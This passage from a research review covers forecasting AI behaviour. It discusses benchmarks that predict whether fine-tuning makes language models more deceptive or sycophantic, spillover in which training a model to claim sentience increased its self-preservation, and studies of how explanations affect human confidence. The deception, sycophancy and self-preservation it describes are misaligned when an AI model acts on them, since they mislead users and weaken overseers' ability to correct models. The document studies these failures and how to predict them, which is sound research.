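A simplified example shows how this reproduces the patterns. Suppose features don't affect each other, all values start at 0, training continues until the goal object's value reaches 5, and the agent learns shapes four times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross will give "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The agent will prefer a blue cross (4) to a red ring (1), so shape outweighs colour.

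The same agent is then trained on a red diamond. "Red" is already worth 1, so the agent has to add only 4 more, again split four to one between shape and colour. "Diamond" gets 3.2 and "red" rises to 1.8, while "cross" keeps its value of 4. The method therefore predicts that the agent will choose a black cross over a black diamond with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 69%, even though it has just learned to seek diamonds.

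Brown and Young tested the full method on 298 agents. It predicted the agents' preferences better than random guessing and better than a version that used only the last stage of training. It also worked on agents with two stages of training when they chose its settings using agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so knowing what the stages were would help a forecaster more than knowing their order.

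The mazes are a favourable case for prediction because the researchers knew all the relevant features in advance and used one kind of network. Someone who fine-tunes a language model has no short list of features that determine its behaviour.

### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a forecaster can predict the effects of fine-tuning a language model. Each forecasting question specifies a model, a set of training examples and a kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that the training will make the failure more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift when it trains on harmless data. The researchers measure each kind of failure with 200 multiple-choice questions.

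In one dataset, for example, the assistant answers questions about finance with confident predictions such as "a 15% downturn" and never admits uncertainty. A forecaster might have to say whether training on this dataset would make a model more deceptive. The full benchmark has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The main test uses 426 of these questions. Their models and datasets are all new to the forecaster, and the models are more capable than those in the earlier cases.

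The failure increased in only 22% of the test cases, so always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time. The researchers therefore use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all wouldn't change it.

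Seventeen leading language models made forecasts after reading 100 of the training examples, with AUROCs ranging from 0.48 to 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, both about the same as guessing. Models that predicted the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448.

The researchers' own forecaster scored 0.801. It combines four signals:

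- how often this failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- a language model's rating, after it has inspected the dataset, of how consistently the examples demonstrate the failure
- the highest such rating for any of the failures
- how often the target model shows the failure before training

A simple statistical formula turns these ratings into a probability, using weights fitted to 2,336 earlier cases. It relies almost entirely on the highest rating, which measures whether the examples strongly demonstrate misbehaviour of any kind. This weighting is consistent with the lesson of emergent misalignment, that the topic of the bad examples matters less than how bad they are.

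When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, so it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did. But its probabilities for an increase were much less accurate than the formula's. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the formula's 0.134 and the roughly 0.173 it would have got by always forecasting 22%.

These results cover small datasets of 1,000 examples and one training method. They may not carry over to ordinary conversations. When the researchers used the forecaster to remove risky examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations.

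### Spillover between traits

Fine-tuning can also have side effects when the developer is trying to teach something harmless. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three language models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the change in 23 others, which they call spillover. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience made it more inclined to preserve itself.

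The researchers then compared several ways of predicting spillover. The table gives the rank correlation between each set of predictions and the measured changes.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same examples | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
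| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 at best |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the trait definitions and test questions, but not the results. Its predictions were less accurate than those from a test that needs only a system prompt (a written instruction) and no training. Claude also produced the prediction from human traits, using its recall of how strongly the traits correlate in people, so that prediction doesn't measure how well people can forecast.

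The average effect of training on other traits predicts behaviour surprisingly well, even though it ignores the trait in question. Almost any fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B refuse fewer harmful requests and care less about the user. The changes moved the model towards an earlier version that lacked the character its developers had given it, so Hunter and colleagues suggest that the new training partly undoes that character. A forecaster who thinks only about how two traits are related will miss this general drift, which may be one reason Claude did poorly.

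The side effects also depend on the training method. When the researchers rewarded the models for showing a trait instead of having them imitate examples, the pattern of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with the pattern from imitation. To predict the side effects, someone therefore needs to know both which trait a developer wants to strengthen and how the developer plans to do it.

### Two other ways to predict the effects of fine-tuning

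Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They trained models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how training on each value affected the others. Predictions based on the similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated with the results at only 0.05, while predictions based on a model's internal activity as it applied the values correlated at 0.45. The written descriptions therefore seem to be a poor guide to the side effects of training, though a person reading them may understand more than software that compares sentences.

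Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, start from the trained model. They measure how often it gives unsafe answers on its training topic, then estimate the rate on another topic:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home-repair rate would be 54%.

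For each pair of topics, five models from different families mostly followed the same line. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in sycophantic ones. In one exception, where the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine, the slope β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

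Knowing how the developers trained the model improves these forecasts. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, but training only its last three layers made the line for unsafe answers less steep. Two models that gave equally bad medical advice could therefore differ in how much bad advice they gave on other topics.

### Intuition and small experiments

In the spillover study, running an experiment on a similar model worked about twice as well as asking Claude to reason about the problem. An experiment can pick up effects that nobody has thought of, such as the drift that comes with almost any fine-tuning. It would also have revealed emergent misalignment, if the tester had asked questions on topics outside the training.

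In *Alignment Forecasting*, some language-model forecasters received the results of training weaker models on the same dataset, but they still did worse than the four-signal formula, which had no results for that dataset. One possible reason is that the effects of training can change with a model's ability, and these results came from weaker models. Another is that the forecasters had to use judgement to turn the results into probabilities, which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly even with good signals.

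The formula relies on past experiments too, not on intuition alone. A language model reads and rates the examples, but the weights and base rates come from 154 earlier fine-tuning runs. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that about 1,000 past cases were enough for most of the benefit. A forecaster without time for a new experiment may therefore do well by rating the data and checking how often similar ratings preceded a failure.

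We don't know whether people would do better or worse than the language models at any of this. Brown and Young, Chen, Lee and colleagues, and Hunter and colleagues compare their methods with formulas, other training runs and language models, but not with people. An alignment researcher might score higher than the best unaided language model's AUROC of 0.65 by remembering relevant experiments that the model overlooks, or lower by being misled by examples that seem harmless. The only evidence here on how well people predict is the survey on emergent misalignment, which covered one result.

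## Why explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

The 28 students who predicted GPT-4's answers became much more confident when they could read its explanations, but hardly any more accurate. Results like this one can support up to three separate claims, and each claim needs different data:

- Explanations raise confidence. Researchers have to measure confidence with and without an explanation, preferably in people assigned at random to one or the other. The students saw every question without the explanation first, so a second look may have made them surer.
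- Explanations do not raise accuracy. This also takes both conditions, plus enough predictions to rule out a gain worth having. A small study that finds no significant difference hasn't ruled one out.
- Explanations weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Researchers need a confidence rating for every prediction in both conditions, so that they can check whether people are still surer of their correct predictions than of their wrong ones.

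Suppose someone makes ten predictions without explanations and gets six right, with 80% confidence in those six and 50% in the other four. Their average confidence is 68%, so they are overconfident by 8 points. Now suppose explanations raise every rating by 15 points without changing any prediction. Overconfidence rises to 23 points, but the person is still 30 points more confident when right than when wrong, so the ratings distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones as well as before. If the explanations had instead brought all ten ratings to 83%, the average would be the same, but the ratings would no longer distinguish them.

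The word "confidence" also covers several beliefs. People may be confident that they can predict an AI, that they understand it, that its answers are correct, or that they could do its job themselves. An explanation can raise one kind of confidence and lower another.

### Four explanations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, 100 people had to work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing and rate their confidence in each answer. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The situations came from the game in which the agents had trained, with no deliberate shift from the training conditions.

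The four explanations were a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a statement of its next action, and a saliency map. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of confidence and the number of answers that percentage is based on, so "80% of 5" means four of the five answers were correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

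| Explanation | All | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 80% of 5 | 31% of 32 | 49% of 92 | 56% of 213 | 60% of 58 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 56% of 16 | 31% of 72 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 149 | 35% of 31 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 56% of 9 | 29% of 42 | 29% of 129 | 30% of 172 | 21% of 48 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 21% of 14 | 17% of 83 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 143 | 24% of 45 |

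With the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, except in the five answers where people were very unconfident. With the next-action explanation, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but this trend depends on the highest and lowest confidence levels. Accuracy was flat across the three middle levels, which include 343 of the 400 answers. Ten of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct, compared with about 14 expected from the average accuracy for this explanation, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that confidence did not predict accuracy here.

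People were too confident in their predictions of the next action. They were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were right.

How well people felt they understood the policy did not predict their accuracy either. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding at 3.56 with the videos and 3.50 with the next action, although they were almost twice as accurate with the videos. With the reward charts, people had the second-best accuracy but gave the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding.

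The wrong answers followed patterns. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagreed about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. With the next action, people chose "stay alive" in 36% of their answers, and they were right about 46.5% of the time when it was the true goal. Choosing it equally often at random would have been right 36% of the time on those questions, so a preference for sensible goals explains much of that success. The reward charts worked well only for the agent trained to die quickly (50.5%). It was the only one with negative rewards, so noticing the minus signs was enough to identify it.

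Everyone in the study saw explanations, so the study shows that people were overconfident after seeing them, but not that the explanations caused the overconfidence.

### Ratings and proxy tasks

Ratings are easy to collect, and many researchers use them to compare explanations. They were just as uninformative in Hase and Bansal's tests, and people in the experiments on defendants called interactive explanations useful although their decisions did not improve. Buçinca and colleagues tested both ratings and another common shortcut, the proxy task, in which people predict an AI's decision from its explanation instead of using the AI to help them make a decision. In two online experiments and a think-aloud study, results on proxy tasks did not predict results on real decisions. Ratings were misleading too, since the people who judged meals preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer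 of the AI's errors.

Attention may be part of the reason. People who have to predict the AI's verdict read the explanation because they need it to answer, while people who have to judge the meal can look at the meal and ignore the explanation. For anyone who wants to forecast a policy, prediction is the real task, not a proxy. But good scores on a prediction test may not mean that a supervisor who is busy with other work and makes forecasts only in passing will predict as well.

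One large study did find a link between explainability ratings and performance. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered questions about short texts with advice from a virtual agent. Those who rated the agent as more explainable trusted it more (p < 0.0001) and performed better (p = 0.01). However, they rated the agent at the end, having seen the correct answer and their running score after every question, so doing well may have led them to give better ratings. The study also measured performance by how accurately people answered the questions, not by how well they could predict the agent.

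### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of many things besides AI. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

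*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four suspected causes of this overconfidence. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. If they can name a system's parts, they tend to think they know how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, and they rarely practise giving one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know anything they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

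Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI produce the illusion. Participants saw loan applications, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and assigns part of that difference to each feature of the case. For example, the average estimate was 32%, and having three or more dependents lowered the estimate for one applicant by 7 percentage points.

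Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. One group of 107 worked alone online, and another group of 40 worked with a moderator on a video call.

| Stage just completed | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model's predictions alone | 4.33 | (not included) |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
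| Predicting the model's output | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate fell into, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk, so random guessing would average 6/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.9 correct answers. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85. Both groups had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought. Online participants ended up with a lower opinion of their understanding than before they saw any explanations.

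Writing an explanation clearly lowered people's ratings when a moderator was present but, unlike in the classic illusion, not significantly when they worked alone online. The online participants spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, while the moderated group spent almost ten. Most of the online participants noticed nothing wrong until they saw their results.

Some participants' comments show how the illusion can arise even when explanations highlight the right facts in each case. After a few examples, they remembered a rule such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another fact, such as the applicant's gender, had contributed. They couldn't tell how far a pattern extended beyond the cases they had looked at.

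The experiment is weaker evidence about what explanations add. Ratings rose from 4.33 to 4.75 after participants spent extra time with the model, which might have raised ratings even without explanations. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so we can't tell whether explanations improved accuracy.

### Explanations without content

If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, an empty one, which psychologists call "placebic", should reassure them too. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said only that she had to make copies.

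In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read how the app would use the details to calculate calories and nutrients.

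Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with 8 of those with empty explanations and 6 of those with real ones. Trust followed a similar pattern. The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each of the groups with explanations chose it, but nobody without explanations did.

With only ten people per group, any conclusion is tentative. The text meant to be empty also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is what the four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted. The app was a dummy with no real algorithm, so predictions of its behaviour could not have been accurate or inaccurate.

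Other experiments found that poor explanations can make people trust an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed participants explanations of an image classifier's individual decisions. Participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's verdicts on whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any, and participants tended to rely on their own intuitions.

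The difference may be whether people can check an explanation against their own judgment. Most people can judge a picture or a song for themselves, so they can disagree with a doubtful explanation, but they have no opinion about how a diet app uses someone's height.

### Longer answers

Longer explanations might also reassure people, if they take length as a sign of knowledge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct, so they were predicting the model's success rather than what it would say.

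One set of experiments, with 179 people, varied how certain the explanation sounded and how long it was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons.

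Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, people assigned the correct answer a higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis suggests that the first two figures do not really differ. Longer explanations therefore raised confidence without measurably weakening its link to accuracy, which was already very weak.

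We can't be sure that length itself was responsible. Longer explanations usually contain more reasons, and these may have convinced people. Most participants lacked the expert knowledge to check them. On the multiple-choice questions, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

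The models' explanations conveyed less about their accuracy than their internal probabilities did. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the certainty expressed in the explanation roughly matched the internal probability. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

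The ordinary explanations also made people overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. Someone used to easier questions would have expected higher accuracy. The comparison between long and short explanations doesn't have this problem, because each version appeared equally often with each question.

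### A placebo test with language models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared real and mismatched explanations on tasks with right answers. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. They assessed a program that forecast one French household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the forecast and the data behind it, and in some conditions also an explanation in fluent prose, written from SHAP values by one of the same two models.

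| Task for the judges | Guessing | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the forecast's error? (four ranges) | 25% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 25% | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Will the forecast rise, fall or stay similar if the inputs change? | 33% | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| How large is the error, after studying five examples? | 25% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Is the forecast reliable? (ordinary weeks) | 50% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
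| Is the forecast reliable? (falsified weeks) | 50% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant. The margins of error in the other comparisons are wide enough that the prose could still have helped substantially. The judges were also bad at estimating errors. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges were in either of the first two rows.

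In the placebo experiment, some judges saw prose written about a different week. Their accuracy was 45.8%. Their confidence averaged 3.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.95 with the correct prose and 3.81 with no prose. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The figures fit that conclusion, but the increases are tiny, and the one for the mismatched prose narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding prose to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

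The last row is a real test of distribution shift. The researchers falsified the record of past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and the program based its forecasts on these figures. The written explanations described the resulting forecasts as if nothing was wrong. Judges called 70% of these forecasts reliable when they saw no explanation and 85% when they saw one.

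The prose made the judges more willing to say "reliable" about both ordinary and falsified weeks. The odds of that answer rose from 19 to 59 on ordinary weeks and from 2.3 to 5.7 on falsified ones, which are similar proportional increases. The judges therefore told the two kinds of week apart about as well as before, but they raised the alarm less often. For someone who relies on the alarm, this is as harmful as if the judges had become worse at telling the weeks apart, though a stricter threshold for answering "reliable" might correct it.

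### When explanations help

*Why not both?* (2025) found that explanations clearly improved people's knowledge of a model. The 112 participants judged whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model that used eight facts about each person. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw how confident the model was, and a third saw its record on each kind of prediction as well. The fourth group had all of this plus SHAP charts, which showed how much each fact mattered in that case and on average.

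In a final test, the group with charts did significantly better than the group with predictions alone at predicting the model's output for a new person and at saying which change would reverse it. When asked to name the most influential fact in a particular case, 64.3% of the group with charts answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. The group with charts was no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

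People who saw the charts felt they understood the model better than the two groups who saw its confidence or record did. They did not feel they understood it significantly better than the group who saw only predictions, although that group knew less about the model. The researchers think the predictions-only group projected their own reasoning onto the model, while a reminder of the model's uncertainty made the confidence and record groups more modest. Compared with predictions alone, the charts therefore raised accuracy more than felt understanding.

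One reason for caution is that the test had only two questions about predicting the model's output. Another is that only the group with charts got an introduction to reading them and had to pass a quiz on it to take part. The quiz may have left a more careful or able group, since those who passed judged incomes better than the predictions-only group even before they saw any help from the model.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that explanations lowered confidence. In its first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of apartments, and could delegate any apartment to an AI without seeing its estimate. Half were first shown charts of how the AI generally weighed features such as floor area. These agents expected to get 43.7% of prices right to within 10%, compared with 54.2% for the others. They actually got 14.4% right, compared with 10.8% for the others, which was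 not a significant difference. Their overconfidence was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with 43 for the others. The agents who saw the charts also delegated more apartments, and the average error of the final estimates was 45% lower.

A second experiment measured finance and insurance workers' confidence in each prediction of whether a borrower would repay. The charts lowered confidence by 6.5 points on loans that people usually misjudge and by 3.6 points on loans they usually get right. The link between confidence and accuracy became slightly stronger.

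These results concern people's confidence in their own work, so they conflict less with the others than they seem to. The study is still one of the negative results on forecasting a model, because the charts did not improve the estate agents' guesses of what price the AI would give. The charts also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the AI was.

The income study is the real exception, and the form of the test probably accounts for some of the gap. Chromik and colleagues also used SHAP on a table with a few named facts, but most of their questions had five possible answers, while the income model had only two outputs. Knowing which facts matter most may be enough to tell which side of $100,000 a prediction falls on, but not to tell a 30% risk from a 50% one. Participants in the Chromik study also had to infer the general pattern from individual cases, whereas the income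 charts showed averages. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the explanation that worked best also gave the most direct evidence for the question, since a video can show an agent pursuing its goal.

Whether an explanation lowers confidence seems to depend on whether it contradicts what people already believe. In the loan experiment, confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who saw a close match. People were not assigned to agree or disagree with the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but reactions to the Eurovision explanations fit the same pattern. If this pattern holds for agents, an explanation that matches a wrong belief will not weaken it. For example, someone who thinks the CoinRun agent is after the coin has no reason to become less sure when an explanation of an ordinary level shows the agent running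 towards the coin.

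## Which demonstrations and descriptions improve predictions

In an ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the far right, so a viewer can't tell whether the agent is seeking the coin or just moving right. A level with the coin elsewhere can show the difference. More generally, a demonstration should help a viewer to the extent that the policies they still consider possible would act differently in it.

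The value of a demonstration therefore depends on the viewer's beliefs as well as on the policy. Suppose a viewer thinks the agent never makes mistakes and has seen it run past a misplaced coin. The viewer would learn nothing from seeing it run past a second one, but seeing it reach a wall it can walk through would show whether it is seeking the wall or just going right.

### Judging an update from one board

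*Assessing Policy Updates* tested this idea on 280 people, who judged whether an agent had improved. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play one board of its grid game and marked the moves they would have made differently. Software then replaced the policy with whichever of several similar pretrained policies agreed with the most corrections. The researchers warned people that an update could make the agent worse.

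One group only read a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side on one board and chose which to keep. They saw one of the following:

- the board they had just corrected
- a board drawn at random from 18 varied ones
- the board where the two policies' scores differed most

A choice was correct if the policy the person kept had the higher average score across the 18 boards. This tests generalization to other boards of the same game, not to a deliberate distribution shift. Random guessing would be correct half the time. In the group without a choice, 65% of updates raised the average score, so accepting every update would be correct about 65% of the time.

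People who saw the contrasting board made significantly more correct choices than any other group. The difference was largest for harmful updates, which they judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. They also did slightly better on helpful updates, so the contrasting board hadn't just made them more suspicious of change.

Seeing the same board was better for the narrower task of judging whether the update had helped on that board. When the update had helped, people who saw the same board judged this correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the contrasting board. Those who saw the same board also agreed more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction hardly differed (4.98 for the same board and 4.90 for the contrasting one), so satisfaction ratings would not have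 shown which demonstration helped people generalize.

At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play for a bonus. The contrasting-board group was the only one in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves. This suggests that the group relied on the agent more appropriately. They also tended to delegate more often than the other groups, but the difference was clear only against the random-board group.

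The researchers needed both policies and the true scoring rule to choose the contrasting board. A developer with the wrong scoring rule could pick a board where the difference doesn't matter to the user. Even with the right rule, the largest difference may not be typical. Suppose an update lowers the score by half a point on 17 boards and raises it by 6 points on the eighteenth. The update lowers the average score by (17 × 0.5 − 6) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.14 points, but the contrasting board would be the eighteenth, which shows a large improvement.

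### Summaries of disagreements

If the true reward is unknown, a developer can still look for situations where two policies choose different actions. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, built an algorithm that does this:

1. It runs one agent in a simulator and checks at every step what the other would do.
2. When they differ, it lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps, then returns it to the point of disagreement.
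3. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each agent reaches different situations.
4. It ranks the disagreements and shows the most important ones in short clips with both agents on the screen.

To rank a disagreement, the algorithm compares the states that the two agents end up in. It scales each agent's value estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adds them together:

importance = |combined value of one final state − combined value of the other|

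If the agents value one final state at 0.9 and 0.7 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9.

In the first of two studies, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. One agent averaged 110,000 points, and the others averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People had to pick the better agent in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time. Those who saw situations where the two agents would act differently did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Some people with the separate summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. They couldn't tell whether this was a mistake without seeing what the other agent would have done there.

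The second study asked 45 people which of two driving agents showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. Disagreement summaries were clearly better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for only one pair of agents, partly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it in the same lane in every clip. People's confidence did not differ between the two kinds of summary in either study.

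The ranking formula can miss disagreements that reveal a difference in goals. Suppose one agent seeks the coin and the other seeks the wall. The first assigns a value of 0.9 to ending at the coin and 0.2 to ending at the wall, and the second assigns the reverse. The combined value is 1.1 for both final states, so the formula gives the disagreement an importance of zero. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) proposes a different filter, which separates differences in preference from differences in ability. It keeps disagreements where both agents estimate the same achievable value in a situation and achieve it equally well by their own estimates, but strongly prefer different actions.

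### Critical states and the action not taken

A developer with only one policy to show can pick states where it strongly prefers some actions to others. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, 2018) call a state critical if the value of the best action is far above the average value of all available actions. They showed people these states, then asked them when they would take control from the policy.

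In the first study, 72 people saw screenshots of the table-tennis game Pong. The researchers made up the sets of critical states to find out which flaws people would notice. When a set showed the policy making a wrong move, people trusted it less and took control more often. When a set left out an important kind of state, the omission should have warned people that the policy might miss balls coming from above, but their trust did not fall significantly. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong move because people have to think of the missing screenshot themselves.

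The second study used two trained driving policies. The better one crashed about once in 700 steps and the other about once in 640. The weaker policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in several new situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. However, they were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so they may have trusted the weaker one too much.

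Summaries based on critical states can miss the same kind of state as HIGHLIGHTS, because both methods rely on the policy's own values. In the invented CoinRun example, the edge of the pit scores 9.0 − 5.67 = 3.33 and the coin on the platform scores 8.2 − 8.03 = 0.17, so a summary based on critical states would also show the pit and leave out the coin.

Another way to create a contrast is to show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) forced a driving agent to take its second-best action, then let it follow its usual policy for several more steps. Viewers saw the actual and alternative paths in one video. In some conditions they also saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected.

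People judged which of two things each agent prioritized, such as speed or changing lanes. If they could also answer that the agent had no preference, as in Septon and colleagues' earlier study of reward bars, random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Explanation | 115 people, one type each | 49 people, all three types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | (not included) |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
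| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcomes and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this ordering problem and gave almost the same result. Confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last of the three, and one called it "too confusing".

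The contrast is useful only if people can see it. Amitai and colleagues first chose states by the gap between the values of different actions, but the cars usually returned to their original path right after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost identical. They therefore chose states where the two paths ended in situations of very different value. When they used typical driving situations instead, many of which were uninformative, neither explanation on its own reliably beat guessing.

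### Teaching a robot's policy

The methods so far compare policies or actions without tracking what the viewer has learned. Machine teaching adds a model of the viewer and picks the examples that should lead them to the right conclusion.

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every step and some unknown number of points for driving through mud. It takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least two points. Another two-step detour would teach an ideal learner nothing new. If the robot then drives through a patch that it could have avoided with four extra steps, the penalty is at most four points, so two well-chosen demonstrations have narrowed it to between two and four.

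In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum look for the smallest set of demonstrations that would give an ideal learner all the information about the reward that demonstrations can provide. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested such sets on people. Participants knew which features affected the robot's score but not how much each one counted. After watching the demonstrations, they traced the route they expected the robot to take in new layouts. A route was correct if it earned the best possible score. The number of possible routes varies, so the test has no simple chance level, but a random route would rarely be correct.

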